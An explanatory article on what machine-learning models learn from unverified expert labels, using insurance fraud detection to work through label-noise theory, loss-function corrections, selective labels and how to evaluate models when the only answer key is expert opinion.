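# What models learn from expert labels that may be wrong, with insurance fraud detection as the main case

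## What a model is trained to do when its labels are expert judgements

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to predict an answer from past cases that already have one, called a label. Some labels are facts, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Often no such fact is on record, so organisations train on a professional's judgement, such as a moderator's decision that a comment was toxic, a manager's rating of an employee, or a claims investigator's conclusion that a driver was lying. Nobody has verified these expert labels, and they may be wrong. Insurers have used statistical models to pick out suspicious claims since the 1990s, so it matters to them what a model learns from such labels and whether it can do better than the people who supplied them.

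### One injury claim on its way through an insurer

In an invented but ordinary case, a driver in California claims medical costs for a neck injury after another car bumped hers at low speed. She reported the accident twelve days later, nobody called the police, and her policy was three weeks old when it happened. The insurer knows only part of what she knows about the accident. In *Insurance Fraud*, Derrig (2002) describes claims handling as narrowing that gap, at a cost, until the company can either pay an appropriate sum or refuse.

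In Derrig's idealised version of the process, the insurer first sorts every new claim quickly. It pays the simplest claims at once. Others lapse on their own, as about a fifth of claims do in one class of Massachusetts injury cover. The rest, including the neck injury claim, go to an adjuster, the employee who assesses and settles claims.

*Section 2698.35* of the California Code of Regulations requires each insurer to give its claims staff a written list of red flags for every line of insurance and have them compare claims against it. *Section 2698.30* defines a red flag as any fact or circumstance that supports an inference that someone may have committed fraud. If this insurer's list includes late reporting and very new policies, the adjuster refers the file to the special investigation unit (SIU), the insurer's team for suspicious claims. *Section 2698.36* generally requires the unit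 to investigate every credible referral, whether it came from a colleague or from software, and a referral counts as credible if it contains a red flag.

An SIU investigator interviews the driver, asks for her medical records and looks up her earlier claims. The insurer may then pay in full, negotiate a lower sum or refuse to pay. According to Derrig, Massachusetts insurers routinely negotiated when they suspected that a claimant had exaggerated a real injury. Under the California Insurance Code, an insurer that "reasonably suspects or knows" that fraud may have occurred has 60 days to report the claim to the state's Fraud Division. Dutch insurers can also enter a claim they judge fraudulent in a shared warning register, which other insurers consult (van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues, 2023, *The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims*).

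Suspected fraud is rarely prosecuted. In fiscal year 2021–22, the California Department of Insurance's Fraud Division received 12,643 reports of suspected motor fraud, opened 512 new cases and sent 277 cases to prosecutors, according to the department's page *Automobile Fraud*.

Several of these steps leave a record that a modeller could later use as the label "fraud".

| Record in the file | What it establishes | How it could mislead about the driver |
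|---|---|---|
| Referral to the SIU | The file contained a red flag and someone passed it on | She reported late because the pain came late |
| SIU finding of fraud | An investigator found the evidence convincing | The investigator misread her medical history, and no court checked the reasoning |
| Reduced settlement | She and the insurer agreed on a lower sum | She needed the money quickly |
| Refusal to pay | The insurer concluded that it owed nothing | She could not document her treatment |
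| Report to the Fraud Division | The insurer had an objective reason to believe that fraud may have occurred | The reason had an innocent explanation |
| Conviction | A court found the case proved beyond reasonable doubt | Seldom, but very few claims ever get this far |

Derrig would keep the word "fraud" for criminal acts that a prosecutor could prove to the standard in the last row. The industry uses the word far more broadly, so the number of frauds counted in a set of files depends on which definition the counter uses.

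### Features, labels and the loss function

A data scientist building a fraud model starts from a table of past claims, with one row per claim. The columns hold features, the recorded facts that the model may use. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses such a table from a Belgian insurer. Its features include the policyholder's age, the months between the start of the contract and the incident, the number of claims in the previous five years, the days between the incident and the report, and whether the police came. One more column, the label, is headed "fraud" and holds yes, no or unknown. The insurer's own inspectors supply the yes or no after an inquiry.

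The model is a formula that turns a claim's features into a score between 0 and 1. Campo and Antonio (2024), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, write it as P(Y = 1 | x) = f(x), the probability that a claim with features x is fraudulent. They add that the historical data for fitting f usually come from experts' judgements of investigated claims. In those data, Y is an inspector's conclusion, although the equation uses Y to mean fraud itself.

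Inside f are adjustable numbers, for example one weight per feature, and training is the search for good values of them. A loss function defines "good". It compares the score p with the label and returns a penalty, and one of the commonest versions is short enough to give in full:

- if the label is "fraud", the penalty is −log(p);
- if the label is "honest", the penalty is −log(1 − p).

The computer adjusts the weights to make the average penalty over the training set, the claims used for training, as small as it can. The data scientist then runs the finished model on a test set, claims not used in training, to see whether it has learned patterns that apply to new claims or has only memorised its examples.

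If the driver was honest but the investigator labelled her claim fraudulent, a model that gives the claim a score of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives it 0.1, which is much nearer the truth, incurs a penalty of 2.30, about twenty times as much. Training therefore adjusts the weights towards reproducing the investigator's mistake.

The insurer wants to know whether a claim is fraudulent. This is the target, and its actual value is the ground truth. Every claim has a ground truth, since the driver either lied or did not, but the penalty is calculated only from the score and the label.

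The same holds for claims in bulk. Suppose a hundred claims have identical features, and investigators labelled 30 of them as fraud although only 10 were. A model must give all hundred the same score. If that score is 0.10, the true share of frauds, the average penalty is about 0.76. At 0.30, the share that investigators labelled as fraud, the penalty falls to about 0.61, and no other score brings it lower. The training has worked correctly, but the objective is wrong, because the penalty is lowest when the score matches how often investigators label such claims as fraud rather than how often the claims are fraudulent.

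Testing does not expose the substitution either, because the test labels come from the same source. In Derrig's method for building a claim-sorting model, experts can supply the classification that the model learns, and a later step tests the model's output against expert assessment. If the model matches the label on 95 of 100 test claims, that figure measures its agreement with the experts. Its accuracy against the ground truth might be lower or higher.

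Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) make the general argument in *Ground(less) Truth* by separating measurement, which decides what recorded quantity will stand for the target, from prediction, which fits a model to that quantity. Held-out data can show whether the prediction step succeeded but not whether the measurement step did, because they don't contain the target either. Strong test results are therefore not enough to show that a model predicts the target. The paper also describes the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child-welfare models, which assumes that a model predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. A perfect model trained on SIU findings would predict every investigator's verdict, but any concern about whether those verdicts are right would remain.

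Some practitioners choose their words with this in mind. The head of anti-fraud at one Dutch organisation told van den Berg and colleagues that his company calls its system a fraud risk model because "the model itself doesn't detect fraud" and a person always decides. He also wants claim handlers to report any fraud they find that the model scored low, so that the developers can improve the model. That is sensible, but it means that human judgement both shapes the model and decides what to do with its scores.

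### Four ways a label can depart from the target

Labels go wrong for different reasons, and a model does not respond to all of them alike.

Random label error varies between labellers or occasions and does not depend on the features of the case. For example, one adjuster might pass the driver's file while another, at the end of a bad day, refers it. An adjuster who suspects everybody also produces random error if the office assigns files at random and the table doesn't include the adjuster's name. Campo and Antonio's simulator generates artificial claims and stores each claim's true status separately from the expert's verdict. The simulated expert errs at random on 1 per cent of investigated claims. Because honest claims far outnumber frauds among investigated claims (roughly 9,200 to 190, calculated from Campo and Antonio's published averages), even this low error rate puts about a third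 of the expert's "fraud" labels on honest claimants.

Suppose the adjusters all believe that low-speed collisions cannot injure a neck. They will then repeatedly disbelieve honest claimants in the same kind of case. This is systematic label error, meaning error that the features predict. A model that has the repair bill among its features can learn the experts' mistakes as readily as their correct judgements. An insurer's own procedures can spread such errors. If every adjuster receives a written list that includes a misleading red flag, they will all tend to make the same mistake, and asking a second adjuster will not reveal it. Guerdan and colleagues draw a related distinction from measurement theory, between a label's reliability (whether it comes out the same each time) and its validity (whether it captures the thing of interest).

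A label can also accurately record something other than what the model is meant to predict. It is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. In a study of Spanish motor claims by Artís and colleagues, which Derrig discusses, a claim counted as fraud when the claimant admitted it and the insurer refused payment or cancelled the policy. Such a label may record admissions without error, but it measures who confesses, so a practised liar who does not confess is labelled honest.

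The remaining departure is that only some claims have a label. At the Belgian insurer, inspectors formally investigated fewer than 1 per cent of claims in a year and labelled fewer than half of those as fraud. Labels that exist only for the cases someone chose to examine are called selective labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, using the example of bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through that example, in which a judge detains a defendant before trial and nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come back to court. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces "verification bias", the term for a similar problem in medicine, to 1983 work on diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers could check only in patients whom doctors had sent for a definitive examination. Insurance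 is more like the medical case than the bail case, because an uninvestigated claim is already either honest or fraudulent, whereas a detained defendant has no court date to miss.

How the modeller treats uninvestigated claims matters a great deal. One option, which Campo and Antonio take from Óskarsdóttir and colleagues, is to group them with the honest claims, but then every fraud that nobody examined enters the training set under the wrong label. In the simulation, rules such as selecting claims filed within a year of the previous one send about 9 per cent of claims to the expert. About 2.01 per cent of all claims are fraudulent, but only 0.26 per cent are labelled as fraud. These proportions come from the simulator's settings, not from a real insurer, but they show that the labels can miss most fraud even when the expert is nearly always right. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018)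 argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail for this problem, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers saw.

### Two claims about what follows

People who work with such models commonly draw two conclusions. A chief analytics officer stated one of them to van den Berg and colleagues: "if there's bias in the data, there will also be bias in the model". A testable version of this, here called the inheritance claim, is that a model trained on expert labels repeats the experts' errors on new cases. To test it, a researcher needs a kind of insurance claim that experts misjudge at a known rate, a model trained on their labels, and new insurance claims of the same kind whose truth is known by other means. If the inheritance claim is true, the model will err in the same direction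 as the experts and about as often. If the model's errors on those cases are much rarer than the experts' errors, or unrelated to them, the inheritance claim is false for that kind of case.

The other conclusion, the ceiling claim, is that a model trained only on expert labels cannot be more accurate, against the ground truth, than the experts who supplied them. One sound counterexample would refute this claim, but it would have to meet three conditions. First, the answers used to score the model must not come from the same experts. If they do, the experts score 100 per cent by definition and the model can at best match them, so the results will show a ceiling whether or not one really exists. Second, the training data must not contain any verified outcomes. Third, the comparison must specify the expert standard, since a model could be more accurate than the average adjuster but less accurate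 than the majority vote of a panel.

Accuracy depends on two error rates. The miss rate is the share of true frauds labelled honest, and the false-accusation rate is the share of honest claims labelled fraud. A model that flags almost nobody will accuse fewer honest drivers than any investigator does, but it will miss nearly every fraud. Showing a clear improvement on the experts therefore requires either lowering one rate without raising the other or stating in advance how many misses are as bad as one false accusation.

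A model can be more accurate than the experts who labelled its data only if it doesn't repeat all of their errors. If it repeated every one and made none of its own, it would be exactly as accurate as they are. Avoiding some of their errors isn't enough, however, because the model may make new ones. The adjuster heard the driver's voice on the telephone, while the model has only the columns of the table, so it might avoid half of the adjuster's mistakes and still be less accurate overall.

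## Theory: which label errors cancel out and which are learned

In the example of a hundred identical claims, the average penalty was lowest when the score equalled the share that investigators had labelled as fraud. This is true in general for log loss, the penalty used in that example. If experts label a share q of claims with the same features as fraud, the average penalty for a score s is −q log(s) − (1 − q) log(1 − s), and setting the derivative to zero gives s = q. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data therefore learns the label probability, which is the probability that an expert would label a claim with given features as fraud. Whether the model learns the experts' errors depends on how the label probability relates to the true probability of fraud.

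### From the true probability to the label probability

Let p be the true probability that a claim with given features is fraudulent, m the experts' miss rate and f their false-accusation rate (f no longer stands for the model). A "fraud" label can arise in two ways. Either the claim is fraudulent and the expert catches it, which has probability (1 − m) × p, or it is honest and the expert accuses the claimant wrongly, which has probability f × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

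label probability = (1 − m − f) × p + f.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive this formula in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), on the condition that the rates m and f are the same for every kind of claim and add up to less than 1. If they added up to 1, the label probability would equal f whatever the truth, so the labels would carry no information.

If experts miss 40 per cent of frauds and accuse 2 per cent of honest claimants, the formula becomes 0.58 × p + 0.02. A claim with a true fraud probability of 0.80 then gets a score of 0.484, and one with a true probability of 0.50 gets 0.31. A certain fraud scores only 0.60, because experts catch 60 per cent of frauds.

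The scores are too low, but their order is right, since the formula is a straight line that slopes upwards. If an SIU can investigate 200 claims a month and takes the 200 with the highest scores, it will pick the same claims as it would from the true probabilities. The low scores cause errors when someone reads them as probabilities or applies a fixed cut-off. An insurer that flags every claim scoring above 0.5 will flag only claims whose true probability of fraud exceeds 0.83. To flag claims that are more likely fraudulent than not, it has to lower the cut-off to 0.31. If it regards a false accusation as four times as bad as a missed fraud, it should act only above a true probability of 0.80, which means a score above 0.484.

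*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) applies the same result in gamma-ray astronomy. When the error rates are constant within each class, researchers can learn the scoring function directly from the noisy labels and then only need to find the threshold.

### How a model can become more accurate than its labellers

The ceiling claim fails in a simple case where experts judge 80 per cent of claims correctly, their errors fall at random on every kind of claim, and the features determine whether a claim is fraudulent, so that p is either 0 or 1 for each combination of features. Here m and f are both 0.20, so the score approaches 0.80 for every fraudulent claim and 0.20 for every honest one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model's accuracy against the ground truth approaches 100 per cent, although a fifth of its training labels are wrong and nobody has verified any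 of them.

It can do so because its score for a claim draws on the labels of all similar claims, and an expert's mistake on one file affects only one of those labels. If the training set contains eleven claims of the same kind, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a wrong label, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is about 1.2 per cent. If each label has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, that figure rises to about 25 per cent, and reducing it to 2 per cent takes roughly a hundred such claims. A model that memorises each training claim separately does not get this benefit.

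This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the features determine whether a claim is fraudulent. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of claims of some kinds are fraudulent, and 30 per cent of claims of the other kinds. A model can then be right at most 70 per cent of the time, by guessing the likelier answer for each kind. Experts who are right 80 per cent of the time would still beat it, presumably because they heard or saw something that the data doesn't record. If the rates were 90 and 10 per cent, the model could be right 90 per cent of the time and beat the experts. So when errors are random and equally common in both directions, a model with enough data will beat its labellers if the recorded features predict the truth better than the labellers judge it.

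Experiments with artificial errors show the effect and how it depends on the data. Natarajan and colleagues generated points in two classes that a straight line could separate, flipped 40 per cent of the labels in each class, and trained a model with a corrected loss function. It classified 98.5 per cent of the points correctly. On a harder artificial data set, where the classes overlap, a standard method scored 90.8 per cent with clean labels and 88.5 per cent with 40 per cent of them flipped. Results on small real data sets were much weaker. On a heart disease data set with 270 cases, the corrected model's accuracy was 83 per cent when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. It fell to 57 per cent when 40 per cent were wrong, close to the roughly 56 per cent that always choosing the more common class would have achieved.

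The model must also be flexible enough to represent the label probability. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) points out that for simple models, typically linear ones, even mild random label error can lead to results close to guessing. This need not happen with every data set, but it matters to insurers because logistic regression, a standard tool for fraud scoring, is a linear model.

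### When error rates depend on the claim

The error rates may instead differ between kinds of claim. Claim A belongs to a type of staged collision with flawless paperwork. Its true fraud probability is 0.60, but experts miss 90 per cent of such frauds and wrongly accuse 2 per cent of the honest claimants. Claim B was reported late on a new policy. Its true fraud probability is 0.10, but these red flags make adjusters suspicious, so they miss 10 per cent of the frauds and wrongly accuse 20 per cent of the honest claimants.

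The same formula gives claim A a score of 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.068 and claim B a score of 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.27. An SIU working from the highest score down would reach B long before A, although A is six times as likely to be fraudulent. More data doesn't help, because it only brings the model's scores closer to these values. The label error here is systematic, and the model does inherit it.

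Real experts' error rates probably fall between constant and varying without any pattern. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves how much a model can still learn correctly in some of these intermediate cases. The table assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model, and two error rates that add up to less than 1 on every claim.

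| How experts err | Ranking of claims | Yes-or-no decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| m and f equal, and the same on every claim | Correct | Correct |
| m and f unequal, but the same on every claim | Correct | Correct only after moving the cut-off |
| m and f equal on each claim, but higher on some claims than others | Can be wrong | Correct |
| m and f vary separately from claim to claim | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

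Two claims illustrate the surprising result in the third row. One has a true fraud probability of 0.90, and experts err on it 40 per cent of the time in either direction. The other has a true fraud probability of 0.70, and experts err on it 5 per cent of the time in either direction. Their scores are 0.58 and 0.68, so both are correctly above 0.5, but the claim more likely to be fraudulent has the lower score.

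The result for the 0.5 cut-off does not extend to other cut-offs. An insurer that wants to look at every claim with a true probability above 0.20 would need a cut-off of 0.23 for claims on which experts err 5 per cent of the time, and 0.38 for claims on which they err 30 per cent of the time. It can't set these cut-offs without knowing the error rate for each kind of claim. This is a serious limitation because an insurer rarely has reason to act at exactly 0.5.

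Menon and colleagues also identify two conditions that together ensure case-dependent errors leave the ranking intact. First, experts must err most on claims whose true odds of fraud are close to even, and less as the truth becomes clearer in either direction. Second, the miss rate minus the false-accusation rate must not rise as claims become more likely to be fraudulent. Claims A and B break the second condition because this difference rises from −0.10 for B to 0.88 for A.

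They tested the favourable pattern on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for digits that were hard to tell apart. They compared ordinary regression with the Isotron, an existing algorithm that they show can also learn from labels with this pattern of error. With 30 per cent of the training labels wrong, the Isotron classified 95.7 per cent of new digits correctly and ordinary regression 94.5 per cent. With 45 per cent wrong, the figures were 80.9 and 68.7 per cent. Both models were far more accurate than their labels, but the researchers had first removed the digits that prevented a straight line from separating the two classes. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people err more often on hard cases and the features determine the correct label. An adjuster who is sure that low-speed collisions never injure anyone makes a different kind of error,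 which can be just as common on claims that a better-informed person would find easy as on hard ones.

### Why the labels alone cannot identify the bias

Claim A's score of 0.068 is consistent with the description above, in which 60 per cent of such claims are fraudulent and experts miss nearly all the frauds. It is equally consistent with 5 per cent of such claims being fraudulent and experts having a miss rate and a false-accusation rate of 2 per cent each, since 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.02 is also 0.068. Both cases produce the same labels in the same proportions, so a model trained in either would have the same scores and the same agreement with held-out labels. An insurer therefore could not determine from those labels which case it was in. The label probability for each kind of claim is known, but it depends on three unknown quantities, namely the fraud rate, the experts' miss rate and their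 false-accusation rate.

To get any further, the modeller needs information or assumptions from outside the data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that earlier methods either assumed the error rates were known or estimated them using clean labels, redundant labels or additional assumptions. To get clean labels, an insurer would have to establish the truth for a random sample of each kind of claim, including kinds that experts normally pass. Redundant labels, from several experts on the same file, help only to the extent that the experts don't share the same mistakes.

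One can assume that the error rates are constant and that the data include some claims that are certainly honest and some that are certainly fraudulent. The lowest score is then f and the highest is 1 − m. In the earlier example the scores would run from 0.02 to 0.60, which gives the correct rates of 0.02 and 0.40. But if no combination of features made fraud more than 50 per cent likely, the highest score would be 0.31. The same reasoning would then wrongly put the miss rate at 0.69, and no one could tell from the labels that the assumption had failed.

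The modeller could instead assume that a claim's features determine whether it is fraudulent and that experts are usually right. Any disagreement between labels on identical claims is then error, and the error rate is the minority label's share of the labels. For claims with the same features as claim A, the modeller would conclude that all are honest and that experts wrongly accuse 6.8 per cent of the claimants, when most of the claims are fraudulent.

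A more ambitious proposal is to model what the labeller believed when giving the label. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea for people who rate the output of AI systems and may not fully understand it. In this theory, an evaluator's rating is a sum over the features the evaluator believes the output has, each multiplied by the value the evaluator places on it. Those features may differ from the ones the output actually has.

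In one of their examples, an evaluator dislikes security flaws but misses one in an otherwise valid piece of code, and so rates the code as simply valid. If the evaluator never notices a flaw in any of the rated code, the ratings contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes flaws, or even whether the evaluator dislikes them at all. If the evaluator also rates a second piece of valid code and does notice its flaw, subtracting the first rating from the second gives the value the evaluator places on flaws. The evaluator is still wrong about the first piece, but someone who knows what the evaluator believed about both can interpret the ratings correctly. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the evaluator's values can be recovered if the features of every possible output are weighted combinations of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the rated outputs.

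The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the modeller knows both the true features and the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré call exact knowledge of the beliefs unrealistic, and they look for conditions under which an approximate model would be enough. An insurer also has a harder problem than recovering an evaluator's values, because it wants to know a fact about the claimant. If it learned that its adjusters regard injuries in low-speed collisions as impossible, it would know that their "fraud" labels on such claims mean little, but it would still need other evidence of how many of the injuries were real.

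### Correcting the loss function

If the error rates are known, the modeller can build them into training. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary penalty with a combination of two penalties, the one for the label on file and the one for the opposite label. Write F for the penalty that a score would incur if the claim were labelled fraud and H for the penalty if it were labelled honest. The corrected penalties are

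- for a claim labelled fraud: [(1 − f) × F − m × H] / (1 − m − f);
- for a claim labelled honest: [(1 − m) × H − f × F] / (1 − m − f).

With m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the corrected penalty is 1.69 × F − 0.69 × H for a "fraud" label and 1.03 × H − 0.03 × F for an "honest" label. Experts label a true fraud "fraud" 60 per cent of the time and "honest" 40 per cent of the time. Weighting the two corrected penalties by those percentages gives an average of exactly F, the penalty a correct label would have produced. The same calculation for an honest claim gives exactly H. On average, then, training works as if the labels were correct.

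The correction becomes less reliable as the labels get worse, because it divides by 1 − m − f. This divisor is 0.58 for the rates in the main example but 0.08 for those of claim A, and dividing by 0.08 multiplies the chance variation in a sample more than twelvefold.

A simpler method keeps the ordinary penalties but weights them by label. With the same rates, mistakes on claims labelled fraud get a weight of 0.69, and mistakes on claims labelled honest get a weight of 0.31. With unlimited data, this amounts to moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.31.

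Both methods need m and f, or stand-ins for them. Natarajan and colleagues chose the settings in their experiments by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performed best on held-out data, whose labels were also noisy. When m and f differ and data are plentiful, this favours the setting that best reproduces the labels, errors included, so it is a poor substitute for measuring the rates. The researchers also report that the methods still work fairly well with moderately wrong values, which is more useful to an insurer with a rough estimate from an audit.

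*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a version of the correction that uses a separate set of error rates for each case and is also correct on average. In principle, it would put claims A and B back in the right order, but the modeller would already have to know that experts miss 90 per cent of frauds like A, which is the bias being corrected. *Peer Loss Functions* proposes a loss that does not require knowing the error rates, but no loss can distinguish between the two worlds that both give claim A a score of 0.068.

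Even a successful correction leaves individual cases in doubt. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) took five clinical data sets, treated the recorded labels as true, and relabelled some of the positive cases as negative. When they relabelled 40 per cent of the positives in a mortality data set of about 20,000 patients, an ordinary logistic regression trained on the result misclassified 33.2 per cent of patients. Natarajan and colleagues' correction reduced this to 19.4 per cent, almost the same as when only 5 per cent of the positives were relabelled.

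Nagaraj and colleagues also measured what they call regret, the share of cases in which someone who has only the noisy labels would misjudge whether a prediction is right. It was 19.5 per cent with and without the correction. It could hardly have changed, because checking a yes-or-no prediction against a label misleads exactly when the label is wrong, whatever the model predicted. But the more dangerous error, a wrong prediction that looks right, fell from 17.3 to 5.8 per cent of cases with the correction.

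For an insurer in the same position, any claim labelled honest might be a missed fraud, and knowing the overall miss rate doesn't show which ones are. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest generating many plausible versions of the true labels from the assumed error rates, training a model on each, and flagging the cases where predictions and reconstructed labels often disagree. A person could then review those cases. The method again depends on having the right error rates.

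This is consistent with the example in which the model approached 100 per cent. In that example the features determined the true label, so whenever a fully trained model disagreed with a label, the label was wrong. In the mortality data the model still got about 19 per cent of patients wrong when very few labels were false, so much of the uncertainty about individuals would have remained even with perfect labels.

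### Costs belong after training, on some evidence

The two kinds of mistake seldom matter equally, so models are commonly trained with a loss function that penalises the worse one more heavily. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on the ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards. They used chest X-rays and a standard collection of everyday images, and gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other.

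Adjusting afterwards did better even on the weighted loss, which weighted training is meant to minimise. For pneumonia, the average weighted loss over five runs was 0.749 with later adjustment and 0.805 with weighted training, and the worst run with later adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. The final decisions improved less. A score for the value of those decisions rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but the average score didn't change for two of the other chest conditions.

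Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that happen together in training, learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to output. With a weight of 99 to 1, the best output is 0.92 for a patient with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 50 per cent chance. These outputs are nearly the same even though the patients' risks are very different, so a model gains little from learning to tell the patients apart. A model trained without the weights gains more from learning the difference, and a simple formula can apply the weights later.

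These experiments did not involve wrong labels, and the weights were extreme. In the example above, the weights that Natarajan and colleagues use to correct for label error have a ratio of only about 2 to 1, so they may not cause the same harm. Still, when the error rates are constant, an insurer can get the correct decisions by training on the ordinary loss and moving the cut-off. This avoids the risk and lets the insurer revise its cost estimates without training a new model. Moving the cut-off does not help with claims A and B, because any cut-off low enough to flag A will also flag B.

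## Measuring accuracy when the only answer key is expert opinion

An insurer usually has to test a new fraud model on its own experts' labels, so the test measures how often the model agrees with the experts, not how accurate it is. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, compares this to grading with "dirty answer keys". Such a test cannot show that the model is better than the experts, even if it is.

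### An accurate model can score lower than a copy of the experts

Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of claims and the experts' labels are right on 80 per cent. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to err whether the experts were right or wrong. Out of 100 claims, the model and the label are both right on 76 (0.95 × 0.80) and both wrong on 1 (0.05 × 0.20). The model therefore agrees with the labels on 77 per cent of claims.

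A second model has learned the experts' habits and gives the same label as they do on 90 per cent of claims, whether or not that label is correct.

| Out of 100 claims | Accurate model | Copy of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, model right | 76 | 72 |
| Label right, model wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Label wrong, model right | 19 | 2 |
| Label wrong, model wrong | 1 | 18 |
| **Agreement with the labels** | **77** | **90** |
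| **Accuracy against the truth** | **95** | **74** |

The accurate model disagrees with the labels on 23 claims and is right on 19 of them, but the test counts all 23 as mistakes. Even a perfect model would score only 80. The insurer sees only the agreement figures, so it would choose the copy.

Agreement with the experts ranks models correctly if each model's errors are independent of the experts' errors. In this example, a model with 90 per cent accuracy would score 74, three points below the model with 95 per cent. But independence is unlikely in fraud detection. Experts who miss 40 per cent of frauds and accuse 2 per cent of honest claimants are twenty times as likely to err on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one, and a model that is cautious about flagging fraud also errs more often on frauds. Their errors will then coincide more often than by chance, even if the model learned nothing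 from the experts. A model trained on the experts' labels may also have learned their mistakes.

A model's score can change when the answer key changes, even if the model stays the same. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people online to relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. On the handwritten digits that people disagreed about, the same trained models scored about 3 percentage points higher against the new majority labels than against the original ones. Handwritten digits are easy to label, and the majority label differed from the original on only about 3 per cent of them.

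### How far the true error can lie from the measured one

The example assumed independent errors, but some limits hold without that assumption. Let d be the share of claims on which the model disagrees with the label, e the share on which the label is wrong, and x the share on which the label is wrong and the model disagrees with it. When there are only two possible answers, a model that disagrees with a wrong label is right.

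The model can be wrong in two ways. It can disagree with a correct label, which happens on d − x of claims, or agree with a wrong one, which happens on e − x. Adding these gives

true error = d + e − 2x.

The share x must be between zero and the smaller of d and e. The true error is therefore highest, at d + e, when x is zero, and lowest, at |d − e|, when x equals the smaller of d and e. The error can reach d + e only if that sum is at most 1, because otherwise some disagreements must fall on wrong labels and x cannot be zero.

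In the example d is 0.23 and e is 0.20, so the true error lies between 3 and 43 per cent. It is 3 per cent if all 20 wrong labels are among the 23 disagreements, and 43 per cent if the model repeats all 20 wrong labels and also gets 23 correctly labelled claims wrong.

Because of these limits, the test cannot prove that a model is better than the experts. The insurer would need an upper limit below e, the experts' own error rate, but d + e is never below e. Even perfect agreement with the labels only proves that the model is exactly as accurate as they are. But if the model disagrees with the labels more than twice as often as the labels are wrong, then d − e is greater than e, and the model must be less accurate than the experts.

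An insurer that assumes independence can calculate the model's true error as a single figure, (d − e) / (1 − 2e). In the example this is 0.03 / 0.60, or 5 per cent, which is correct. Su credits Lam and Stork with an estimate of this kind in 2003. The result depends heavily on e, though. If the insurer believed that its experts erred on 18 per cent of claims, it would put the model's error at 7.8 per cent. At 22 per cent the estimate would fall to 1.8 per cent, and at 25 per cent the formula gives an impossible negative number. Establishing the truth for a random sample of claims through an audit would supply e, but the insurer could then test the model directly on those claims.

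### Cohen's kappa and what it leaves out

Without an audit, the insurer can at least check how often its experts agree with each other. Suppose two adjusters independently read the same 1,000 claims:

| | Second adjuster: fraud | Second adjuster: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adjuster: fraud | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First adjuster: honest | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 94 per cent of claims, mainly because both call almost every claim honest. If each had picked 50 claims at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5 per cent (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

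kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On each of the 60 disputed claims one adjuster must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least 6 per cent. Agreement between them doesn't set an upper limit on those rates. Two adjusters who rely on the same misleading red flag might accuse the same 50 honest claimants and still reach a kappa of 1. The same is true of four coders reading Massachusetts claim files, or of child-welfare screeners who decide similar cases consistently.

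Researchers can also use kappa to measure how consistently a person answers the same question at different times. In *Imprecise Oracles Impose Limits to Predictability in Supervised Learning*, Sifar and Srivastava (2021) asked university students to choose between safe and risky payments. Each student faced 30 problems a week for three weeks. Half of the first week's problems were repeated in the second week and the other half in the third. Among the 58 students who read the odds, the median kappa between first and repeated answers was 0.25. In a second experiment, 47 students learned the odds by sampling outcomes, and the median kappa was 0.40 after one week and 0.32 after two.

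Models of such choices had apparently predicted people's answers better than people's own repeated answers did. A baseline model reached a kappa of 0.43 on one data set from an earlier forecasting tournament and 0.51 on another, but only 0.23 when Sifar and Srivastava tried it on their own data. They suspect that the modellers had overfitted the model, partly fitting it to quirks of the tournament data.

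Unreliable labelling limits how well any model can predict the labels, but a model can legitimately agree with people more than they agree with themselves, a result some researchers find odd. If an adjuster is right 80 per cent of the time, with fresh random errors at each reading, two readings of the same files will agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²), while a perfect model will agree with either reading on 80 per cent.

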